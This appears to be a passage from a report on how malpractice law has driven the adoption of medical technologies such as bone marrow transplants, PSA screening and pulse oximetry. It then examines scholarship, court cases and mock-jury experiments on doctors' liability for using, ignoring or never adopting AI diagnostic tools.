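The wide availability of the transplant also delayed the evidence. The National Cancer Institute had begun randomised trials, but a woman who believed a transplant was her best chance had little reason to join one and risk being assigned to ordinary chemotherapy when she could have the transplant elsewhere. About 5 percent of breast cancer patients receiving transplants were in a randomised trial. Two of the institute's three remaining trials were recruiting at about half the planned rate, and a fourth had closed for lack of patients. Insurers' refusals to pay were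 a smaller problem by then, at least at the best-known centres. The oncologist William Peters told CancerNetwork that in one of his trials, insurance had kept only four of 105 eligible patients from being randomised.

In an American trial published in 2000 of 199 women whose cancer had spread, 32 percent of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38 percent of those on conventional chemotherapy. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but it did not favor transplants. The one trial that had shown a large advantage, from South Africa, turned out to be fraudulent. For women with earlier, high-risk cancer, a 2011 analysis of 15 trials with 6,210 patients found fewer relapses after a transplant but no significant gain in survival.

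Some of the harm was foreseeable at the time. The Los Angeles Times reported in April 1994 that 5 percent or more of patients died of the treatment itself. At a 5 percent death rate, the 4,000 transplants of 1994 would have killed about 200 women. If the trials had shown a benefit, the early patients would have been lucky, but the decision to pay for the treatment outside trials would have been no better justified.

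### PSA screening

The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test measures a protein in the blood that tends to rise in men with prostate cancer, but also in many men without it. The FDA approved it in 1986 for monitoring men who already had the disease and in 1994 to help find new cases. By the early 1990s, doctors were screening large numbers of healthy men, though no randomised trial had yet shown whether screening saved lives. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and treating them with surgery or radiation can leave a man impotent or incontinent.

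Professional bodies responded by advising doctors to explain the benefits and risks and let each man decide. In July 1999, Daniel Merenstein, a trainee family doctor in Virginia, did this with a 53-year-old man and recorded the conversation in the man's chart. The man did not have the test. He later moved to another doctor, who ordered it without discussing it with him. The man turned out to have an advanced, incurable cancer.

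Merenstein (2004), in *Winners and Losers*, describes the trial that followed in June 2003. He had expected the patient to deny that the conversation took place. Instead, a major part of the case against him was that he should have ordered the test without discussing it. Four doctors testified that they did this with men over 50. Merenstein found this persuasive, since probably more than half of doctors practised that way and Virginia law judged care by what doctors did. The defence presented national experts and the guidelines of every major professional body. In closing, the patient's lawyer attacked evidence-based medicine as a way of saving money. The jury cleared Merenstein but found his training programme liable for $1 million.

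This is one defendant's account of one trial, and juries do not explain their verdicts. The jurors may have wanted the wealthier defendant to compensate a dying man. But the case shows how an unproven test can become hard for doctors to omit. The custom rule gave the patient's lawyer an argument that did not depend on whether the test helped. Causation should still have been hard to prove, because nobody could show in 2003 that finding the cancer earlier would have changed the outcome, but the jury awarded damages.

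Merenstein writes that in the year before the trial he stopped discussing the test's risks with patients and ordered more tests generally. His former practice happened to be studying how doctors and patients decided about PSA screening, so researchers could check whether his colleagues did the same. *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer Screening Before and After Losing a Lawsuit* (Krist, Woolf and Johnson, 2007) compared 180 patients seen before the practice as a whole learned of the case with 165 seen after Merenstein's article appeared. PSA testing rose from 84 to 90 percent. The share of doctors who said they had made the decision themselves rose from 3.3 to 11.1 percent, but patients noticed no such change. Discussions were as long as before and covered as many topics.

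Krist's team concluded that the data on shared decisions did not support the idea of defensive medicine. The rise in testing is at least a hint of defensive medicine, since the national rate was flat over the same period, at 54 percent of men aged 40 or over in 2002 and 52 percent in 2004. But the rise amounts to about ten extra tests among the 165 men, in a study designed for another purpose, at a practice that Krist partly owned. If a $1 million verdict against their own practice changed these doctors' testing so little, it is unlikely to have had much effect elsewhere, although the practice was already testing 84 percent of these men, which left little room for an increase.

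Lawsuits explain little of the spread of PSA screening, which was already common before Merenstein met his patient. Patients' and doctors' belief in early detection is a simpler explanation. The case is better evidence of lock-in, because his residency programme had to pay damages for teaching its doctors to follow the guidelines.

Later trials partly supported both sides. In 2009 an American trial found no reduction in deaths from prostate cancer, though many men in its comparison group had been having the test anyway. A larger European trial found about 20 percent fewer deaths from the disease among men offered screening. After 23 years the European researchers estimated that screening prevented one such death for every 456 men invited. The doctors who testified against Merenstein's programme were therefore right that testing could save a life but wrong to treat it as harmless. In 2018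 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that reviews screening, advised that men aged 55 to 69 should decide individually after talking to a doctor, the conversation Merenstein had offered his patient 19 years earlier.

### Pulse oximetry in anaesthesia

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually of a finger, to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. During an operation it can warn the anaesthetist that a breathing tube is in the wrong place or the oxygen supply has failed. Either fault can cause permanent brain damage within minutes, but the anaesthetist is in the room and can often correct it at once.

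Malpractice costs were among the reasons for adopting the device. In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3 percent of the medical faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts, according to Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. Eichhorn chaired the committee that wrote Harvard's monitoring standards in 1985, so he is an interested witness, but documents from the time support him on this point. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, report that questions from Harvard's malpractice insurer led the committee to review past claims. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), which announced the new rules, named rising malpractice claims as a problem they might help to solve.

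The Harvard standards required an anaesthetist to be present throughout and to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, but they did not require an oximeter. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar national standards in October 1986, after a committee had studied insurers' files on past accidents (APSF, *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*). These only "encouraged" oximetry, partly because many hospitals did not yet have the machines. The society made it a requirement in 1989. Both bodies deliberately chose the word "standards" over "guidelines". Eichhorn writes that an anaesthetist who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient would certainly lose in court, which gave everyone an obvious reason to comply.

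Insurers then gave doctors discounts for using the device. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists the discounts by state. In Massachusetts, anaesthetists who agreed to follow the standards and use oximetry got 15 to 20 percent off from 1987. Alabama and Indiana offered 20 percent, and a Texas insurer raised its discount from 6 to 25 percent. Louisiana's main medical insurer required oximeters. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring*, a proposal for a stricter equipment standard, estimated that the anaesthetist and hospital together paid $69,429 a year in premiums for each operating room, so a 20 percent cut in that total would have saved nearly $14,000 per room.

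The evidence at the time consisted mostly of accident reviews. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for a federal project on patient safety, conclude that the ASA adopted its standards with "only speculative evidence of their benefit". The best before-and-after data, which they also describe, cover more than a million anaesthetics at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Anaesthesia alone caused 11 major accidents, and reviewers judged eight of them preventable by better monitoring. Only one of the eight happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985, but the drop was not statistically significant.

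The randomised evidence came in 1993, from a Danish trial of 20,802 surgical patients. Staff with an oximeter diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often as staff without one, and gave more oxygen in response. Twelve patients in the oximetry group showed signs that their heart muscle was short of blood, compared with 26 in the other group. But 10 percent of the monitored patients and 9.4 percent of the others had complications after surgery, and equal numbers died in hospital. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), a Cochrane review of five studies with 22,992 patients, found no evidence that oximetry changes the outcome of anaesthesia.

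These results resemble those of the fetal monitoring trials, but they are a poor test of whether oximeters prevent serious injuries. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* estimated that insurers paid about 1.5 claims for every 10,000 anaesthetics, and used this as a cautious estimate of the rate of serious preventable injuries. At that rate, one or two of the trial's roughly 10,400 patients without an oximeter would have suffered such an injury. Even if the device had prevented every one, the trial could not have shown it. Detecting a halving of that rate would take more than 600,000 patients. Islam and Auerbach also suspect that the benefit is too small for a feasible trial to find. Pedersen's team points out that the trials took place in countries where anaesthetic care was already good, and that oximetry might help more elsewhere.

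The other evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. HealthDay's *Survival After General Anesthesia Vastly Improved* reports that deaths caused by anaesthesia worldwide fell from about 357 per million patients before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Some of that fall came too early for the oximeter to have caused it. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates that American deaths from general anaesthesia halved between the 1970s and the mid-1980s, and drugs kept getting safer and training kept improving afterwards.

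Claims also fell. Turpin reports that the Massachusetts insurer received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen before July 1987 and none between January 1988 and March 1989. But many claims arrive a year or more after the injury, so some of the drop probably reflects operations done before the discount began. Eichhorn's own premiums fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991, which he regards as a form of proof, since insurers do not cut prices to be charitable. Turpin notes, however, that premiums were falling for all doctors in some places.

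The oximeter is still the best case for adopting a device early. It was painless and cheap to run, and a false alarm usually led the anaesthetist to check the patient rather than operate. The accident reviews identified a specific cause of injury that the machine could detect in time. Insurers also stood to gain mainly if fewer patients suffered brain damage, whereas the invented hospital described earlier gained from a device that only helped its defence. Fear of lawsuits strongly drove adoption here, probably more than in any of the other cases, and it seems to have pushed doctors towards something useful.

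Early adoption did leave one problem undiscovered. Oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin, especially when their oxygen is low, so the device can miss the emergency it is meant to detect. Manufacturers had probably tested the early devices almost entirely on white volunteers. Researchers did not identify the error until 2005, about 16 years after the ASA made the device compulsory.

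| Technology | Main driver of uptake | Role of lawsuits | Evidence at uptake | Eventual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD in mammography | Extra fee, helped by digital mammography | Probably minor; stored marks could also deter use | Test sets of mammograms, then a few small studies | No more cancers found, and somewhat more false alarms |
| Marrow transplant for breast cancer | Hope among doctors and patients, and hospital profit | Strong, by making insurers afraid to refuse payment | Comparisons of selected patients | No survival benefit, and deaths from the treatment |
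| PSA screening | Belief in early detection | Little in uptake; one costly verdict for following guidelines | The test could find cancers; no trial results on deaths | Modestly fewer prostate cancer deaths, with much unnecessary treatment |
| Pulse oximetry in anaesthesia | Malpractice costs and confidence in the device | Strong, through professional standards and premium discounts | Reviews of past accidents | No clear difference in trials too small to settle it; probably beneficial |

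## When failing to use AI would count as negligence

Anaesthetists had to use pulse oximeters because their professional society required it. Courts can also make a technology compulsory on their own by ruling that a doctor was negligent not to use it, as the Washington court did with the eye-pressure test. Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually treat AI diagnosis this way. Other legal scholars disagree about what would trigger such a duty. Nearly all the debate is prediction, because American courts have decided few cases about medical AI.

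### From better diagnosis to a legal duty

Froomkin and colleagues assume that a machine-learning system has already proved better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, such as reading x-rays. They define "better" by accuracy. The system must make fewer false positives or fewer false negatives without making more of the other, and the difference must be statistically significant.

If a doctor then misses a disease without using the system, the patient can argue that a reasonable doctor would have used it. Doctors with no good excuse would face a substantial risk of liability, so hospitals and insurers would soon require the system, at least as an assistant. The pressure would be strongest in states that ask what a reasonable doctor would do. In states that still apply the custom rule, doctors would face less pressure until most specialists used the system, and then the remaining specialists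 would face more.

Some earlier technologies quickly became part of ordinary care. In 1910 a Washington court refused to treat a missing x-ray as clear negligence, because witnesses said that doctors took x-rays only when being extremely careful. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could support a negligence claim. Automated defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, became standard for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. But both technologies offered more than accuracy. An x-ray could show a fracture that doctors already knew how to set, and studies had found that defibrillators helped more patients survive. Froomkin and colleagues also mention fetal monitoring, where malpractice verdicts continued after studies had undermined the early promises. They don't address that problem for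 AI, because they assume that the system is already better.

They expect AI to spread faster than most medical equipment because a small clinic could send scans to software running elsewhere and pay for each use instead of buying a machine. Even expensive equipment can become legally necessary if many patients share the cost. Early MRI machines cost about $2 million, plus $1 million to install, yet failing to order an MRI scan can now be malpractice.

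A doctor who uses the system but rejects its diagnosis would be taking a "terrible malpractice risk", according to the article, because the patient's lawyer could point to the system's better record if the patient did badly. The article compares this doctor to an airline pilot, since a court may infer negligence when a pilot switches from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. The doctor would still have to reject an absurd diagnosis, because any reasonable doctor would notice that it was absurd.

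Hospitals would at first pay for both the software and the doctors who check it. To save money, they would then employ fewer doctors and give each one more cases, until review became little more than a quick check for obvious mistakes. The doctor would still be liable for errors. Fewer doctors would train in the specialty because there would be fewer jobs.

This would eventually harm the software too. Developers need doctors to label scans to train it, especially when a new kind of scanner appears. If nearly all new diagnoses came from machines, the next system would learn mostly from the last one's decisions, and a consistent mistake might go unnoticed.

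Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies. They argue that excusing doctors who did not use AI would deprive patients of a better diagnosis, and that protecting doctors who overrule it, unless they were grossly negligent, would encourage them to overrule it too often. They prefer a standard of care that requires both the AI system and a physician who meaningfully reviews its diagnosis. Courts would decide case by case what counts as meaningful review. Froomkin and colleagues accept that this would cost more than using the machine alone and that some patients might be unable to afford it.

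The remedy protects the doctor's role, but it also makes the software a legal requirement. If later trials found that the software did not help patients, a doctor who stopped using it would breach the standard until a court or legislature changed that standard.

### What accuracy leaves out

This definition of superiority is strict about false alarms. CAD for mammograms would not have met it, because the software increased callbacks without clearly finding more cancers. Developers can often make a system catch more disease by setting it to raise alarms more readily. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that courts might treat a system as superior if it missed far fewer cases but raised slightly more false alarms. They leave that possibility out of their analysis, though hospitals are likely to face this trade-off often.

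The definition also does not require better patient outcomes. As with PSA screening, some of the extra disease a system finds might never have caused harm.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as the right answer. Froomkin and colleagues note that developers usually train these systems on the judgments of panels of doctors, because few databases link a scan to what later happened to the patient. If the panel tends to label harmless abnormalities as disease, a system that copies the panel will repeat the mistake and still score well.

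Even a prediction that matches what happened to patients can be dangerous to follow. The same article describes a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients without admitting them. It was generally more accurate than simpler models, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where most survived. A doctor who followed the network would have sent those patients home.

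A court that nevertheless accepted accuracy as proof that a doctor should have used a system could overstate the system's benefit, which under Hand's formula is the harm it prevents. If a system raised the share of cancers caught from 85 to 90 percent, it would find five more cancers in every 100 patients who had one. If earlier treatment helped one of those five patients, the system would prevent one injury rather than five.

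Causation raises a different problem, because average accuracy is little help in deciding whether an AI system would have helped a particular patient. Suppose doctors miss 20 of every 100 cancers and the system misses 15. If the system misses only cancers that doctors also miss, it would have caught 5 of the doctors' 20 missed cases, or 25 percent, and a patient who has to show that it would probably have caught the cancer would lose. If the system has the same accuracy but its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', it would have caught 17 of the 20, or 85 percent, and the patient could win on this point.

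Patients may be able to avoid this problem by having an expert run the software on the stored scan. Helling could not have her 1963 eye pressure measured years later, but hospitals usually keep their scans. The expert would need the version available when the doctor made the decision, since a newer one might do better. Even if the software flagged the scan, the test would not show how many healthy patients it would have flagged at the same setting. The patient would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have helped.

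### Berz's conditions for a duty

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, accepts that AI already beats doctors on some diagnostic tasks. One Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of case studies, while experienced doctors had less than a quarter of that success rate. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic written cases, groups of AI models outperformed 85 percent of doctors, and groups combining doctors and AI did best. If accuracy on written cases were enough to create a duty to use AI, many doctors might already be breaching it.

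Berz argues that under English law, failing to use an AI system is not negligent merely because the system is more accurate than the average doctor. It may be no better than the doctor being sued, and despite its higher average accuracy, it may make more mistakes with patients who have rare conditions or belong to minorities under-represented in the training data. Performance can also fall once a system is used in hospitals, and Berz cites research in which widely used hospital models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Using AI also takes compliance work. Official guidance for Britain's National Health Service lists 29 steps, 20 of them legally necessary.

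Berz would recognise a duty to use a system only if it met three conditions. The system must have regulatory approval for sale. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, must have endorsed it for its effectiveness and cost. The developer must also disclose enough about its data, intended use and limits for a doctor to judge when to trust it.

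If all three conditions held, doctors would normally have to use the system or explain why they had not, for example because it was unavailable, the patient refused it, or the case was outside its intended use. General unease about AI would not be enough. A court could blame a doctor for rejecting a particular recommendation only if the doctor had also been able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it.

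English judges can already reject a profession's reasons for not using a test. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), where the court found it illogical not to refer a patient to hospital for available tests when there was even a small chance of serious harm. That ruling concerned a patient who needed further investigation and did not make every more accurate test compulsory.

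Both articles allow for a duty to use AI, but on different conditions. Under the American argument, a patient might establish the duty at trial with accuracy figures and expert witnesses. Berz would require an outside body to assess the system first. This is a better safeguard against an unproven tool, as long as the body checks whether patients benefit. Professional endorsement is not proof of better outcomes, since the American anaesthetists' society required oximeters before any randomised trial results were available. The United States also has no single public body with NICE's role.

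Berz leaves open the possibility that, once a system is in general use, custom might take the place of formal endorsement, and doctors would have to justify departing from the system's advice. An English judge could still reject an illogical custom, but a hospital that buys a system early could help make its use customary before it has been formally assessed. Fetal monitoring spread in much this way.

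### Following and ignoring AI advice today

The table shows the likely outcome of a lawsuit in an American state that applies the custom rule, while AI is not yet part of ordinary care. It covers patients for whom the chosen treatment turned out badly and the alternative would have been better.

| Software recommends | Doctor gives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Usual treatment | Doctor not liable |
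| Usual treatment | Unusual treatment | Doctor liable |
| Unusual treatment | Usual treatment | Doctor not liable, though the software was right |
| Unusual treatment | Unusual treatment | Doctor liable, though the doctor followed the software |

The software's recommendation does not change the result in any row. A cautious doctor would therefore use AI to confirm the usual treatment and ignore it when it recommends something else. Here the custom rule slows adoption because it makes the software less valuable to a hospital, particularly if the software's main advantage is finding better treatments that doctors rarely consider.

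The results will probably change as more doctors rely on AI. Doctors who follow bad advice from a trusted system may gain protection fairly soon, because they could call respected colleagues who also rely on it as witnesses. Doctors who ignore good advice are less likely to lose their protection quickly, because the respectable-minority defence also covers older methods.

Froomkin and colleagues think this defence would not help a minority of doctors who refuse a demonstrably better technology. They would limit it to cases in which the medical evidence is in dispute. That rule is sensible for an unproven tool, because the defence would protect doctors until good evidence settled the question. But De Vries and colleagues reviewed malpractice cases and found that courts do not always follow it.

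### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. The medical cases fell into three groups. Some concerned software used to manage care, such as a drug-ordering screen that misled doctors into thinking they had scheduled a medicine. In others, doctors had consulted software before making a decision. The rest involved software inside a device, including an infusion pump that gave a fatal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly. In all three groups, somebody was using the software when the patient was harmed, so the cases give little guidance on the liability of a doctor who never used it.

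Patients often lost these cases because they could not identify a specific defect. Showing that the software gave a wrong answer was not enough. Courts also seemed to treat AI like any other software, so a ruling about a simple program could affect later cases about machine learning.

Writers on medical AI often cite *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a case about a fairly simple program. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to an Alabama clinic in August 2015, worried that he had inherited the heart defect that had killed his father. The clinic gave him a package of up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a Texas company whose staff entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal according to fixed protocols. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother said that a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died on 5 October,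 and a private autopsy found a different inherited heart condition.

In May 2023, on the family's appeal, the Supreme Court of Alabama upheld judgment for HeartWise on negligence (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Justia). HeartWise's licence left medical decisions to the clinic, and the family had no evidence that the company had entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols. The family's own cardiologist did not blame the program, which he said suited people in their fifties, but said the clinic should never have put Sampson through it. The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its advertising. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because those defendants had never asked the trial judge to rule on them.

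Summaries of the case often leave out these details. Mello and Guha write that the doctors had to face trial over an allegation that they should have scrutinised the software's result, but the court had not judged how strong that allegation was. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer avoided liability because of its licence, but does not mention the revived fraud claim.

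The family argued that the clinic should have sent Sampson to a cardiologist for a full examination, not that it should have used more AI. The case is therefore better evidence of the risk of relying on a limited tool than of the risk of going without one.

### A hospital's own exposure

Patients may argue that a hospital must vet its AI tools as it vets its doctors. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to consider how often a tool is likely to be wrong, whether staff would catch the mistake, how much harm it could do, and how likely an injured patient would be to win compensation. They also suggest using contracts to divide the risk. A developer could agree to pay for errors in the software's output, and the hospital for errors caused by poor installation or misuse. Hospitals are in a good position to bargain because many developers are competing for their business.

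Some of the incentives liability creates are perverse. According to Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), an account of a talk by Mello and Guha, an opaque system that performs poorly may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that it caused the injury. Hospitals and doctors may also be more likely to be held liable when a tool relies on a person to check its output, since the error can be traced to how the person used it. The physician review that Froomkin and colleagues want to require might therefore protect patients while making doctors easier to sue.

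### Claims so far, and forecasts

The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, had seen little litigation over AI by October 2025. Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, said in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) that no documented American malpractice case had centered on AI. Most insurers were reporting only a few AI-specific claims. Her company did not exclude AI from its coverage, but some insurers were limiting AI coverage to uses approved by the Food and Drug Administration, which gives doctors a reason to avoid unapproved tools.

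An insurer is well placed to know about claims, including those that settle before trial. But a patient who says that AI would have caught a missed cancer may bring an ordinary misdiagnosis claim, which an insurer might not record as an AI case. The situation may also have changed since then. In November 2026, Bettelheim's article on the American Medical Association's campaign for legal protection still used the Alabama case as the example of a lawsuit over an algorithm in medicine. That is only weak evidence that no court has found a doctor negligent for failing to use AI.

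Predictions that doctors could be negligent for not using AI go further than the case law. Srivastava told Medical Economics that "not using AI could be seen as negligent", and that relying on it too heavily may be considered careless today. David Simon, a law professor, thought AI very likely to reshape the standard of care, but gradually and one specialty at a time. He doubted that a patient could soon use an AI output in court as proof of what a doctor should have known, because the AI would first have to be the standard of care. In focus groups, 18 American and European surgeons did not see AI as part of the current standard, but many expected it to become so. Mello and Guha say more cautiously that not adopting new tools could eventually be viewed as harmful.

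None of these forecasts includes a date or the amount of evidence a court would need, but they could still influence purchases. A hospital manager who hears that going without AI "could be seen as negligent" might conclude that the law already requires it, as many obstetricians did with fetal monitors.

At least some of the legal advice hospitals receive encourages caution about AI instead. An interview about Mello and Guha's study, published on the Stanford Medicine blog Scope, describes presentations in which lawyers strongly warned clients about the liability risks of using AI, though the researchers found none advising against it altogether. The interview suggests that such warnings could make hospitals too cautious and keep useful tools from patients. A hospital's risk of a claim for using a tool badly currently has some support in decided cases, while its risk of a claim for never buying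 one rests mostly on forecasts.

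## How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

American juries have rarely, if ever, decided whether a doctor was careless to overrule AI, so researchers have tested hypothetical cases on members of the public. In most of these experiments, the doctor already has the software and rejects its output, so the results are better evidence about claims for ignoring AI than about claims for never buying it.

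### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, published one such experiment with Grayson Baird and other colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer in a patient who later died. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

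Two of the versions included an error rate for the software. A false omission rate of 1 percent means that one in every 100 scans the software passes as normal actually shows the disease. A false discovery rate of 50 percent means that half the scans it flags are normal. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

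| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and has a false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and has a false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Each version had about 130 readers, so a gap of less than about 11 points between two versions could easily be chance. When the radiologist had rejected the software's flag, support for the patient rose by 17 points in the bleed case and 13 or 14 in the cancer case, more than chance would normally produce. When the software had also missed the problem, support fell by only 6 and 2 points respectively, so this gave the radiologist no clear protection.

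Telling jurors the software's error rates made a large difference in the bleed case. Those who learned that half of its flags were false treated the radiologist about as leniently as jurors who had heard nothing about AI. In the cancer case, the error rates moved opinion in the same direction, but the changes could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have viewed the two diseases and their outcomes differently.

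In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says people often assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" and judge the radiologist more kindly once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the result for the false discovery rate well, but it fits the false omission rate less well because a 1 percent rate makes the software sound very good. Jurors may instead have reasoned that if such reliable software missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

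That inference can be wrong, because a false omission rate depends heavily on how common the disease is. About five in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, so software that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of only 0.5 percent. A defence lawyer could impress a jury with that figure even though the software was useless.

The real false discovery rate, however, may be higher than 50 percent. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull, AI wrongly flagged 12.65 percent of normal scans and radiologists only 0.17 percent. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* found bleeds in 176 of 3,902 emergency scans, or 4.5 percent. If the first study's software read scans like these, about three-quarters of its flags would be false. Yet the same software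 caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists in its study had missed. Radiologists using it would have good reason to dismiss most of its flags, but would occasionally be sued for dismissing a correct one.

A stored AI flag may also weaken a familiar defence. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. The radiologist's lawyers can reply that anyone can see a bleed after learning that it was there. That reply is weaker if the software marked the bleed before the patient came to harm.

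### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's working method affected blame. They gave 282 people a version of the brain bleed case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms and has a CT scan to check for bleeding. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

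In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) found a breach of duty. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again with the flag, and 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) found a breach. If the reading method made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 5,000 experiments.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the result with no AI, although the two come from separate experiments. It also reports that participants first read a short instruction defining the duty as the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. They therefore applied something like the legal standard, but had no evidence of what radiologists ordinarily do.

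The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions, so the second reading helped only the defence. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra look from the effect of the independent opinion, because the radiologist who read the scan twice both looked again and formed an opinion before seeing the flag.

Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer, and leaves each practice to weigh the time against the legal risk. Reading a scan first without AI might also have a medical benefit, because Bernstein says other work by the team found that incorrect AI results can lead radiologists to make errors they would not have made alone. But a hospital that introduced double reading because of this experiment would be doing it for legal protection, before anyone had shown that patients did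 better.

### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

When software recommends treatment, the doctor may have to choose between its advice and ordinary practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 American adults judge that choice. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer, for whom an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

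*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new samples of Americans and Germans. It included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings in the table mean the decision was judged more reasonable, and so carries less risk of liability.

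| AI recommends | Doctor gives | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Larger dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Larger dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Larger dose | Larger dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |

Participants in 2020 did not apply the custom rule, since the software's advice affected their ratings. They rated giving five times the usual dose on the software's advice as slightly more reasonable than giving the usual dose against that advice. By 2023, American participants' ratings of the two decisions were statistically equivalent.

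Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI tools and may encourage them to. They also predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The later figures don't support that prediction. When the software recommended the standard dose, the penalty for rejecting its advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Slight wording differences between the surveys could account for part of the fall.

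These experiments, like Bernstein's, found that jurors can judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting AI. But most of the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still leaned towards calling the doctor's decision reasonable. A rating of 4.55 is also hard to convert into a verdict, so the ratings are better evidence of which decision jurors prefer than of how often a doctor would lose.

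### Who takes the blame

The management scholars Shefali Patil and Christopher Myers and a surgeon co-author argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that AI is shifting liability onto doctors. They cite research in which people held doctors more liable than hospitals, software vendors or regulators when care involving AI went wrong. Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to avoid mistakes, but also to know when it is wrong, though even its makers often cannot explain its output. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises the article's argument that this places an "almost superhuman" burden on doctors.

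Their article is a viewpoint, not an experiment. *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (McCombs School of Business, 2025) quotes Patil's warning that the burden makes doctors hesitate and threatens patient care, but the article has no data on either effect. The suggested remedies include checklists for evaluating AI output, records of how its advice turned out, and training on simulated patients.

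*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that blame moves from software to the person using it. In the experiment, 199 Americans divided fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company deploying the system and the AI itself. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. They were then told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and were asked to divide the fault again. The AI's share often went to the user and the victim. If juries in medical cases behaved the same way, the doctor would take on some of the software's blame, but the patient might also receive less in damages.

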